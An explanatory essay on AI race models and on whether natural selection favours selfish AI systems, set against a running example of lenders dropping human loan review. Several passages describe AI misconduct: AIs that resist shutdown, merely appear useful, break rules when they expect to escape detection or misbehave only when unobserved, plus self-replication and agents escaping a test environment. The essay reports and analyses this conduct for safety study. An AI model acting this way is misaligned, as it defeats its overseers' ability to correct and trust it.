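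*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reaches a similar result with a model of teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

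In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, where *n* is the number of teams, and if it would have won anyway, it has only added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* equals *μ*/(*en*). With *μ* at 2 and full enmity (*e* = 1), two teams take every precaution, while five teams choose a safety level of 0.4 and run a 60 per cent risk of disaster.

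Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* at 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know no capabilities | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Each team knows its own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Each team knows everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

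Information adds to the danger because it lets teams know when the race is close. Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 1. The runner-up can win only by undercutting the leader's safety level by more than 0.3, so the leader lowers its level to 0.3, where the runner-up could not overtake it even with no safety at all. The risk of disaster is then 70 per cent. A team that knows nothing is more careful, because it may already be ahead, in which case cutting safety would add risk for no benefit.

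Extra teams can, however, reduce the risk slightly when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With *μ* at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five, because only weak teams cut safety in that case and the strongest of five teams is seldom weak. When capability matters little and enmity is low, the race can also be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if each knows only its own.

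These results come from a race in which each team chooses once. A team can use what it learns about a rival to decide how much risk to take, but it cannot reward the rival for holding back or respond if the rival speeds up.

### Adding time and foresight

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can respond in this way. Each firm develops at a speed from zero (a pause) to one (racing), and safety research advances at a speed *g* between zero and one. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. The hazard, which is the rate at which the shared disaster strikes, is zero while neither firm's capability exceeds the level that safety research can handle. Beyond that level, the hazard may grow with the distance above it.

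A firm's profit grows at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's. Pacing means advancing at speed *g*, just fast enough to stay at the safe level. If both firms race, their profits grow faster than if both pace by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), so both prefer pacing together when the hazard exceeds that amount. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up more growth, (1 − *g*)*α*, so racing is the best reply to a racing rival until the hazard exceeds this higher threshold. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, which gives thresholds of 0.5 and 1. If the hazard grows with distance from the safe level, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would give racing from the safe level the same value.

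This gives three regions. Below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Between 0.5 and 1, both are equilibria. Above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not. The thresholds differ from those of the one-off race in an important way:

| | Han and colleagues' short race (setback probability) | Fudenberg and Koh (hazard) |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms prefer restraint above | 0.33 | 0.5 |
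| Restraint is an equilibrium above | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Racing stops being an equilibrium above | almost 1 | 1 |

The two columns use different units, so only the order of the thresholds within each column matters. In the one-off race, there is a wide range of risks at which both firms want restraint but cannot sustain it. That range disappears with foresight, because a firm that speeds up cannot take the whole prize before its rival notices, and if both firms plan to race forever once either breaks the pattern, neither gains by breaking it.

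Foresight explains only part of the difference. Racing stops being an equilibrium at a high hazard partly because Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that slows down keeps earning and, if it was the leader, reduces the danger to itself for as long as it stays in front. In the short race, a firm that is careful and loses gets nothing, so it would not slow down alone unless disaster were nearly certain.

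In the middle region, the small loss from slowing down first can keep firms racing, even though both would gain a good deal from joint restraint. In an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, two equal firms that start at the safe level and pace forever can each expect total profits of 0.400 times their initial profit rate. If they race, each can expect 0.345. If a firm with a small lead slows down until its racing rival catches up, and then resumes racing, it can expect 0.340.

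Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because racing then brings less extra growth. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the two thresholds from 0.5 to 0.1 and from 1 to 0.2. Patience also helps if the hazard grows with distance, since patient firms give more weight to the higher risks that come later in a race. Pacing is harder to sustain if it starts late. When capability is already far above the safe level, the firms would lose too much by pausing long enough for safety research to catch up, so they keep racing, even if pacing would have been an equilibrium from a safer start.

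Cooperating firms do not always choose the safest course either. For some values, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing beyond the safe level, and both earn more than they would from permanent pacing. A regulator who sees firms cooperating therefore cannot conclude that they have stopped taking risks.

### When firms cannot see each other's progress

AI companies usually develop a model internally before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by assuming that a rival sees a new capability only after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds up a lead that its rival cannot erase by racing later. When the hazard is in the middle region and always stays below the upper threshold, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is short enough.

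The longest tolerable lag depends heavily on the danger. With the same figures and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the safe level, Fudenberg and Koh's formula puts it at about 0.61 units of time. By the end of such a lag, a firm racing in secret has a lead that keeps its profit 36 per cent above what it would earn in an even race. At a hazard of 0.6, the longest tolerable lag falls to about 0.09. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag, and mention METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. They also assume that a model creates no danger until its release. If models can do damage while still internal, the lag hides risk as well as progress, and their figures understate the problem.

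Armstrong and colleagues find that information about rivals makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it helps firms hold back. These results are compatible because teams that choose only once can use the information to judge how much safety they must give up to win, whereas firms that can respond later can also use it to make their own restraint depend on that of their rivals. A transparency rule could therefore be harmful just before the end of a race, even if it would help in a long contest.

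In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a harsher case in which a firm that stops can never start again and the danger lasts only while some firm is still advancing the technology. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and the danger grows large enough compared with the gains, both firms eventually stop, but rivalry makes them go further than they otherwise would. In one example, the hazard starts at 0.2 and keeps rising. The race ends when the hazard reaches 0.3 if market share doesn't depend on who is ahead, and somewhere between 0.43 and 0.8 if it does.

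When news of a stop travels slowly enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other would never stop whatever happened, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even where both firms would rather stop at once. With somewhat more trust, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. A firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first, so early stopping can break down as detection gets faster and return only when detection is faster still.

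### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that a larger catastrophe would not deter anyone from racing. In this model, two players, such as states, decide when to deploy AGI. Deployment costs *I* and is safe with probability *π*. If it is safe, AGI is worth *V*, and the follower receives a share *S* of that. If it is not, both players lose *D*. Their expected payoffs are

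leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

Tan assumes that a player deploys as soon as leading is better than following. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same whether the player leads or follows, so it cancels out. Players therefore deploy once *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however large *D* is. But deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only once *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*), which rises with *D*. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, because players deploy there even though they expect a loss.

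Suppose deployment costs 10, is safe with probability 0.8, and leaves the follower with nothing. Players deploy once AGI is worth 12.5, but deployment is worthwhile only above 37.5 if a catastrophe would cost *D* = 100, and only above 262.5 if it would cost 1,000. Believing that a rival's system is less safe strengthens the incentive to deploy first. If a player thinks its own system is safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, then with *D* at 100 the extra incentive is worth 10. That covers the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy however little AGI was worth. Sharing the prize weakens the incentive. With the original figures and *D* at 100, the suicide region closes if the follower receives 40 per cent.

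The cancellation assumes that the rival will deploy if the player doesn't. Tan compares leading with following, and the follower's payoff includes the catastrophe because somebody has deployed. If neither player deploys, there is no catastrophe. When *V* is 20 and *D* is 100, which is inside the suicide region, each player gets 0 if both wait. A player who deploys alone expects −14 and leaves the other with −20. If both try to deploy and each is equally likely to be first, each expects −17. Deploying is then the best reply to a rival that deploys, and waiting is the best reply to a rival that waits, as in the short race with a setback probability of 0.7. The size of the catastrophe matters a great deal to whether waiting is an equilibrium.

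The cancellation also weakens if the players would deploy at different times. Tan assumes that safety improves with research time, but compares leader and follower at the same moment. If one player's patience led the other to deploy later, when AGI was safe with probability 0.9, the follower's expected loss with *D* at 100 would be 10 instead of 20, and leading would be better only if *V* exceeded 25. With *D* at 1,000, *V* would have to exceed 137.5, so a larger catastrophe would again make players wait.

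In a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, mutual restraint is stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that this model describes players before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way each takes the other's acceleration for granted. That is a factual claim about how rivals behave. Fudenberg and Koh's models describe the race better if rivals slow down when they see a competitor do so, and Tan's describes it better if nothing a competitor does affects them.

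### What an equilibrium leaves open

In all of these races, the harm deters competitors only because they would lose something they want for themselves. A gradual loss of human control might leave companies' earnings intact while people lose the ability to correct the companies. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, such a loss adds nothing to the hazard firms take into account. If it were the only danger, the firms would be in the region where racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted losses to society. Their more hopeful results therefore apply to gradual loss of control only if laws, customers or owners penalize companies for it.

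A modeller also needs information from outside the payoff table to predict which of several equilibria the actors will reach. Two firms that face a setback probability of 0.7 might settle on either outcome, depending on their past dealings, what they can promise each other and which moves first. Han and colleagues choose between the outcomes by letting a population of firms imitate one another, which turns the race into a selection model.

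The models also leave out how long it takes to reach equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team lowers its safety a little in response to the others, but they acknowledge in a footnote that their model skips this process by "rushing straight to the Nash equilibrium". Fudenberg and Koh do model time, but only the time that development and safety research take. Their firms follow the equilibrium from the start, without spending years working out what their rivals will do.

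An equilibrium model can still produce gradual change if its payoffs change gradually. In the lenders' game, a lender gains from light review when the cost of heavy review plus the 3 in business it would win exceeds the damage it does to itself. Suppose the cost of heavy review varies evenly among lenders from 1 to 5, and better software slowly reduces the damage from 8 to 4. When the damage is 8, every lender keeps heavy review. By 6, the half with the higher costs have given it up, and by 4, all of them have. Every lender chooses its best reply throughout, and human review disappears at the pace of the software's improvement. The model also predicts that the lenders that pay most for review will drop it first, which could be checked against staffing records.

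But the lenders in this example never go out of business or change what they want, and neither do the firms in the races. The race models also usually assume that competitors know the true risk. Suppose the setback probability is 0.7, and a firm that knows this and expects its rival to know it too takes precautions. If the rival wrongly believes the probability is 0.5, it skips them, because at 0.5 skipping is the better choice whatever the other firm does. The rival then has a 30 per cent chance of winning everything, and the well-informed firm wins nothing. After many such contests, every firm that holds a prize underestimated the danger. If prizes fund entry into the next race, the competitors as a group become more reckless even though no firm changes its mind.

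## Checking whether selection applies to AI

In the last example, the competitors as a group become more reckless although no firm changes its mind. The example meets the three conditions for evolution by natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: individuals vary, later individuals resemble the earlier ones they come from, and some variants spread faster than others. The conditions do not require genes or living things, so a modeller can check them for lenders, ways of reviewing loans, or AI models.

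In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI development meets all three conditions, and that people will probably be worse off as a result. He reasons that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both premises are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

### Hendrycks's argument

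There would be no variation if one trustworthy laboratory supplied the whole world with a single well-designed AI system. Hendrycks thinks this is highly improbable because companies, armies and individuals want different things from AI, so they will adapt general models to their own tasks and give those models different goals and limits.

Inheritance requires only that each new version resemble the one before. Developers usually build a new model by modifying an old one, and even when they train from scratch they reuse designs, data and training environments that worked. AI systems also differ in fitness, because customers adopt some more than others and competitors imitate the popular ones. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users to better browsers, and Microsoft replaced it with one built on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

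AI development meets the conditions for selection about as easily as browsers do, but meeting them doesn't show which traits will spread. To predict that, Hendrycks needs the premise about selfishness, by which he means behaviour that helps something spread its own information, often at others' expense. Such behaviour requires no intention. Male lions that kill their rivals' cubs, for example, leave more offspring, so the behaviour persists.

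Hendrycks expects several traits to help AI systems spread in this way. A system will last longer if it is hard to switch off. A system that only appears useful can sell as well as one that is useful. A system that gains money and influence can achieve more for its owner, who then keeps it. A system told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law".

Competition also leads people to give these systems more freedom. Managers check an AI's work carefully at first, but stop after months without having to correct it. They move from detailed instructions to open-ended ones, and then let the AI use bank accounts or hire staff. Companies that refuse to do this fall behind. Once AI systems help to build their successors, people also have less control over the traits of the next generation.

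The argument about options is weaker than it looks because buyers may reject a system that is willing to break rules. Suppose breaking a rule earns 3, and the owner has a 10 per cent chance of paying a fine of 20. The expected gain is 1, so a system that breaks rules when it expects to gain earns more than one that never breaks them. With a fine of 40, the expected gain is −1, and the flexible system obeys the rule too. If it calculates correctly, it never earns less on average. But the owner pays the fine and suffers the damage to its reputation, so it may refuse to buy such a system. The flexible system then makes more profit per customer but has fewer customers, and it spreads only where buyers cannot recognise the trait or do not mind it.

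Hendrycks also compares Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, with its successors. Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Its successors learn from data or from playing against themselves, and their developers often cannot explain what the systems do. This is good evidence that developers will accept less understanding in exchange for better performance, but not that the newer systems are more selfish.

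Animals sometimes help one another at a cost to themselves, so Hendrycks examines whether the same mechanisms could make AI systems altruistic towards people. Reciprocity, or helping others in expectation of help in return, works only while people have something to offer, much as people now rarely cooperate with ravens. Kin selection favours helping a relative when the benefit, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds the cost, but AI systems are not related to people. Group selection favours cooperative groups over less cooperative ones, but if people contribute nothing, groups of AI systems alone will do better than mixed groups.

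Moral reasoning might help only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths turn out to be good for people, and AI systems act on them. Hendrycks thinks it would be foolish to count on all three conditions holding. An AI maximising pleasure, for example, might conclude that machines could feel more pleasure than people taking up the same space. He is more hopeful about well-designed training incentives, an artificial conscience that blocks harmful actions, and institutions in which many AI systems restrain any that seeks too much power.

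Most of these mechanisms fail only after AI systems have stopped needing people. While people pay for the computers and decide which models to keep, AI systems can spread effectively by serving them, and Hendrycks accepts that reciprocity makes sense during that time. His conclusion therefore depends on whether this period leads to one in which people no longer decide which models to keep.

### Displaced workers and selfish machines

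Hendrycks writes that an AI often behaves selfishly when it automates a task and leaves someone jobless, and he treats automation as a sign that selection favours AIs over humans. By this usage, a program that assesses loans exactly as instructed counts as selfish when the lender dismisses a reviewer. A modeller should test whether an AI behaves selfishly separately from whether selection favours AIs over humans, but this usage merges the two claims.

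The claims that AI displaces human labour and that AIs become selfish involve selection among different things. In the first, employers choose between ways to do a job, such as a human reviewer and a program, and keep the cheaper or faster one. In the second, the variants are AI systems, some of which accept correction while others resist it. To support the second claim, a researcher would have to show that, among systems that do the same job, those that resist correction spread faster.

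Suppose two vendors sell loan software. One vendor's software accepts every correction, and the other's tends to work around them. Over five years, the share of loans that lenders assess by software rises from 10 to 90 per cent, while each vendor keeps half of the business. Software has displaced most of the human reviewers, but there has been no selection for resisting correction. If lenders had instead kept the automated share at 10 per cent and all switched to the second vendor, there would have been selection for resisting correction but no displacement of reviewers.

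Displacement is enough to cause the kind of gradual loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people lose influence because companies and governments no longer need their work. This can happen even if the machines are obedient. Selfish machines would make the loss faster and harder to reverse, but a model of gradual loss of control does not depend on them, so showing that AI systems will stay obedient would not refute it.

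### Cowen's objections

The economist Tyler Cowen raised two objections to Hendrycks in the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, both about the period in which people still choose among AIs. One is that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them. They preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 because it served them better, and few employers look for ruthless assistants. Cowen concludes that AIs will evolve to please people, at least for a while.

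The other is that people can discipline AI systems as they discipline human agents, with contracts that tie rewards to results. In economic theory, an agent who cares only about the average reward can take on all the gains and losses of the work, and then has every reason to do it well, even if nobody is watching. An agent who dislikes risk wants steadier pay, so the contract has to protect it from some bad results, which gives it less reason to work hard. Cowen adds that if AI systems did no useful work, people would stop investing in them, which would be selection against idleness.

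The objection about pleasing people is strong against the idea that ruthless systems will sell best, but weaker against the idea that systems that only appear useful will sell. Hendrycks had already pointed out that developers train models on what people believe to be true, which rewards the models for agreeing with people. There is also evidence that user approval rewards some harmful traits. Contracts have a similar limit, because they cover only what the buyer can measure and cares about. For example, a lender buying software to assess loan applications can reward fast decisions and few defaults, but an applicant whom the software wrongly rejects is not a party to the contract.

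Cowen's main complaint was the lack of a formal model. He put Hendrycks's estimate of the probability of doom at above 80 per cent, and asked why anyone would reach such a conclusion without first building a model that included these two points. The request was reasonable, because the outcome depends on the relative strength of opposing pressures, and a verbal argument can leave those strengths unstated. Formal models have since appeared, including *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), where people control which AIs reproduce but not what successors the AIs design, and *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), where each population affects the other's growth.

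### Domestication

*The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, is the fullest reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but argue that a process can meet them and still be only slightly Darwinian. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who compares evolving populations on several dimensions, such as how faithfully individuals copy themselves and how much their success depends on their own features rather than on luck. In the clearest cases of natural selection, small undirected variations accumulate over many generations of parents and offspring. Most computer viruses are a marginal case, because they copy themselves without varying.

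AI development differs from the clearest cases of selection partly because developers borrow from one another. A lion inherits only from its parents, but a company can take ideas from any competitor, especially one that publishes its models. Boudry and Friederich conclude that lines of descent become tangled and natural selection "loses traction".

That is a good reason to doubt that AI systems will evolve the way animals did, with one lineage slowly accumulating a complex set of instincts. But a single trait can still spread without inheritance, as when Alexander's fish farmers all copied Steve. Copying between competitors is usually faster than waiting for the unsuccessful ones to close.

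Developers also design new versions with some idea of what a change will do, and often replace large parts at once. An equation that Hendrycks cites, the Price equation, makes it possible to compare the effect of design with the effect of selection. Let *z* be a trait and *w* the number of successors that an individual has. The change in the trait's average is

Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

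where *w̄* is the average number of successors and Δ*z* is the difference between a successor and its predecessor. The left-hand term is the effect of selection. It is negative when individuals with less of the trait have more successors. The right-hand term is the effect of whatever changes between generations, including deliberate design.

Suppose two loan programs are equally common. The first refers 10 per cent of applications to a human reviewer and the second refers 30 per cent, so the average is 20 per cent. Lenders then buy three copies of the first program's successor for every copy of the second's, so *w* is 1.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second. If the successors refer applications at the same rates as the originals, selection lowers the average by 5 percentage points, to 15 per cent. If both vendors had made their successors refer 4 points more, the average would fall only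 to 19 per cent, and with 6 points more it would rise to 21 per cent.

So foresighted design can outweigh selection, as Boudry and Friederich suggest, but the vendors would have to add those points in every generation. They are also competing, and if lenders prefer programs that refer fewer applications, a vendor that is alone in adding 6 points will lose sales to one that adds none. Design reliably counteracts selection only if all the vendors have a reason to add the points, such as a regulation that binds them all.

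Boudry and Friederich put most weight on who does the selecting. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. That process meets Lewontin's conditions but favours the opposite of selfishness. In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether the conditions hold, but argue that it is crucial to which traits spread. They say Hendrycks starts with a broad definition of natural selection and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses the criteria.

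They call AI systems domesticated because people decide which ones to develop, release and discard. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 through competition in the wild. But domestication in this sense does not imply safety. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while controlling every step of their reproduction.

An AI that understood how people select might pretend to be docile, but Boudry and Friederich argue that deception cannot explain where its selfishness came from, because a system with a reason to pretend must already be selfish. For natural selection to cause the selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without designers noticing and responding.

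They also dispute that market competition makes technology more dangerous. Aviation became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers avoided airlines with bad records, regulators set standards, and courts made negligence expensive. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had expected competition to erode its standards. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many more uses and ways to fail. AI is also harder to understand, but breeders shaped crops and livestock before anyone understood genetics, with occasional accidents such as potatoes that turned poisonous.

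The comparison with aviation works less well for the lenders. A passenger who chooses an airline is on the plane if it crashes, but when a lender chooses loan software, many of the people who cannot get a wrong decision corrected are applicants, who have no part in the choice. Domestication makes a product suit whoever selects it. If lenders select for speed and applicants lose their means of appeal, domestication has worked as Boudry and Friederich describe, and people have still lost control. Their argument is strong against the prediction that AI systems will become selfish, but it applies much less to gradual loss of control through obedient systems.

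Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could make AI systems selfish and dominant if they copied themselves without supervision and the copies varied and competed for computing power and money. They compare this to domestic animals going feral when they escape and breed without human control. But they doubt that such selection would last, since very intelligent systems might plan their own development instead. Hendrycks's theory would then be less useful, though people would have no more control over these systems than over ones shaped by selection.

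### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in April 2026, the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels make a similar distinction. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment that nobody directs. They warn that current trends may soon produce AI systems that can evolve. According to a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, their main recommendation is to keep the reproduction of AI under complete and centralised human control.

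Existing systems show the difference. In Tierra, an early experiment in digital evolution, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and some became parasites on others. Nobody specified what counted as success. The more recent Darwin Gödel Machine improves coding agents by having a language model write new versions and testing them. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that researchers chose the coding tests that determine which agents have successors, which makes the researchers breeders under the definition that Müller and colleagues use.

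Their more serious objection is that even breeding can go wrong. Developers select AI systems for intelligence, which affects whether people can control them, unlike the milk or fur that farmers select for in animals. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. The example shows that skill need not bring a desire for power. But a chess program can only make chess moves, so the example does not show whether people can supervise a more capable system that also sends emails, writes software and moves money.

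*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds that breeders can test only how a complex system behaves, and may miss rare catastrophic failures. If a lending program fails badly once in 10,000 decisions and its developers test it on 1,000, they have a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure. Lenders that use it for a million decisions should expect about a hundred failures.

Tests also affect what kind of misbehaviour survives. Suppose developers have 1,000 candidate models, of which 90 misbehave openly and 10 misbehave only when nobody is checking. If testing removes all 90, the share that misbehaves falls from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent, but all the misbehaviour that remains is hidden. Boudry argues that apparent deception in language models comes from imitating human writing, and that developers respond by training it out. Both points may be true, but selection can act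 on a trait whatever its origin, so the important question is whether developers can detect the misbehaving models that remain.

The participants also disagree about whether many selectors together act as a breeder does. Once a developer has published a model, anyone can copy and modify it. Müller and colleagues argue that a company may select for docility, but platforms may then select for holding users' attention or evading filters, and adversaries may select for the ability to attack. Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points to the same chain of trainers, deployers and users, so one agent can pass through several rounds of selection with different criteria. Boudry answers that thousands of people bred dogs without any central plan, each with a purpose, and that their different purposes led to different breeds. He thinks a variety of selectors makes it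 less likely that all AI systems will become selfish.

This works where the selectors want different things. But nearly all lenders want faster and cheaper decisions. If every lender prefers the program that refers fewer applications to people, their deliberate choices combine to produce a result nobody intended. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that markets can produce outcomes that no participant wanted, but they would not call this blind selection, because each buyer has a purpose. For a model of structural risk, the name matters less than whether anyone is selecting for people's ability to correct the system.

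Whether an ecosystem of AI systems is close is an empirical question. Müller and colleagues cite reports that AI systems have copied themselves without explicit prompting, by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accept that this is not yet a result of evolution, but say that it makes an ecosystem possible. Evolution also requires the copies to vary and pass on their differences. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) examines whether a language model can do this, and finds that selection makes the models better at replicating. The experimental environment supplied the training and computing, much as a cell supplies the machinery a virus needs to copy itself. The study also found that a lineage that copies itself perfectly stops evolving, so this kind of evolution may limit itself.

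In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A reader commenting on Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* took this as proof that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI had collapsed. The incident does show that developers can lose control of what their agents do, and an agent could do great damage without being feral. AI goes feral when developers lose control of which agents have successors, and OpenAI still decided which models to train next.

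If AI systems started reproducing on their own, trying to remove them could make the problem worse. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotics, which leave behind the bacteria that resist them. Boudry accepts the comparison but expects a long contest, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which well-behaved AI systems would help find and remove the others. Both sides agree that an ecosystem of self-replicating AI would be dangerous and that releasing self-replicating agents should be banned. They disagree mainly about how close the danger is and how bad it would get.

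### A checklist

Asking whether selection applies to AI in general is too vague to settle anything. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, make a similar complaint about the distinction between breeders and ecosystems, which they find useful but hard to govern by until regulators can measure it. They propose checking whether an AI system can create new instances of itself, keep changes such as new memories or tools, vary, face selection, and act on its surroundings. Those checks suit a regulator who is looking at one system. A modeller of a whole market can use five questions:

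| Question | Firms | Practices | Model families |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the unit of selection? | A lender | A rule, such as "staff check 2 per cent of decisions afterwards" | A line of models that share weights or a training method |
| What copies it? | Growth and takeovers, seldom true offspring | Managers, consultants, staff who change jobs | Developers who build successors, users who adapt a model, competitors who imitate it |
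| Who sets its fitness? | Borrowers, investors, regulators | Managers who compare results | Developers, then business customers and regulators |
| How faithful is inheritance? | High while staff and routines stay | Low to moderate, since each adopter alters the rule | Exact for copies, partial for successors |
| How fast are generations? | Years to decades | Months to years | Months |

The entries are rough judgements, and a modeller should replace them with data where possible. For firms, the case for selection is weakest on copying. A lender that grows has no offspring, and Boudry and Friederich count growth without clear reproduction as a marginal case of natural selection. A selection model that tracks market share can still work, but only if review policy affects which lenders grow, shrink or close.

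Practices fit a model of imitation well, because managers can adopt a rule in months without anyone going out of business. The doubt is about inheritance, since adopters may not keep the practice they copy. Suppose light review spreads 10 per cent faster per generation than heavy review, but one adopter in eight soon goes back to heavy review. While light review is rare, the ratio of light-review to heavy-review lenders is multiplied by 1.1 × 0.875, or about 0.96, each generation. Light review therefore declines despite its advantage, unless enough heavy-review lenders switch to it for other reasons. A modeller who measures only profits would predict that it spreads.

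Model families have the most faithful copying, which makes it easy to overestimate how fast they evolve. Hendrycks suggests that many generations of AI could pass in minutes. A company can start a thousand copies of a model in that time, but selection requires variation, and the copies are identical. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* notes that systems that share weights and infrastructure can all fail at once, so the copies are not a thousand independent trials either. At present, a generation is the time between one version of a model and a different successor that people prefer or reject.

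The number of generations then determines how much a small advantage matters. If the ratio of light review to heavy review grows by 10 per cent a generation, light review takes about 48 generations to grow from 1 per cent of the market to half. That is 48 years if lenders revise their practices once a year, and 24 years if the trait belongs to software that vendors replace twice a year. If the ratio grows by 50 per cent a generation, the same rise takes about 11 generations. Anyone who uses a model to predict rapid change from a small advantage should therefore identify what reproduces that quickly.

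A trait can also help one unit and harm another. Light review may raise a lender's profits this year and cause loan losses that close it five years later. Selection among practices would favour light review, while selection among firms would remove the lenders that use it. If lenders copy one another within a year, most of them will have adopted light review before the first failures. To find out which process is faster, a modeller needs records of who adopted each practice and when. Rana and Singh propose that developers of high-impact AI agents keep such lineage records, covering instructions, memories, tools and model versions.

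## Building the selection model and comparing it with the equilibrium

Once a modeller has chosen a unit of selection and a measure of fitness, the replicator equation gives the direction and speed of change. For any one type, it is

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*f* − *f̄*)

where *x* is the type's share of the population, *f* is its fitness and *f̄* is the average fitness of the whole population. The left-hand side is the rate at which the share changes. The share grows if the type does better than average and shrinks if it does worse. The *x* in front of the bracket slows this down for a rare type, which has few members that can grow or attract imitators. It also means that a type that has died out never comes back.

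Suppose light-review lenders grow by 10 per cent a year and heavy-review lenders by 5 per cent. When light-review lenders make up a tenth of the market, average growth is 5.5 per cent, so their share rises by 0.1 × (10 − 5.5), or 0.45 percentage points a year. When they make up half the market, their share rises by 1.25 points a year. At nine-tenths, it rises by only 0.45 points, because average growth is 9.5 per cent, almost as high as their own.

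*Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2009) describes two processes that lead to this equation. Members of each type may multiply in proportion to their fitness, or they may copy better performers with a probability proportional to the expected gain. A modeller can therefore use the equation both for lenders that grow and for lenders that imitate. It does not fit lenders that work out their best reply, since they can adopt a practice that nobody currently uses. If heavy review had died out, a fee on light review would bring heavy review back among lenders that calculate but not among lenders that only copy.

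### How long a takeover lasts

If one type keeps a constant growth advantage of *d* per period, the ratio of its share to the other type's share grows at the rate *d*. For that type to go from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent, the ratio has to rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a 9,801-fold increase. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.2, so this takes about 9.2/*d* periods. That is 184 years if the advantage is 5 per cent a year, and 184 months, or about 15 years, if it is 5 per cent a month.

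The formula fits the lenders' case because a lender gains 3 from light review whatever its rival does. The formula also shows that light review would need a growth advantage of about 46 per cent a year to go from 1 to 99 per cent of the market in 20 years. A smaller advantage is enough if the practice is already common. With an advantage of 5 per cent a year, light review takes 55 years to go from 20 to 80 per cent.

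An equilibrium model with the same fixed payoffs has no such delay. Every lender would gain immediately from light review, so lenders that understood the payoffs would all switch as soon as they could dismiss their staff.

### Where the race ends

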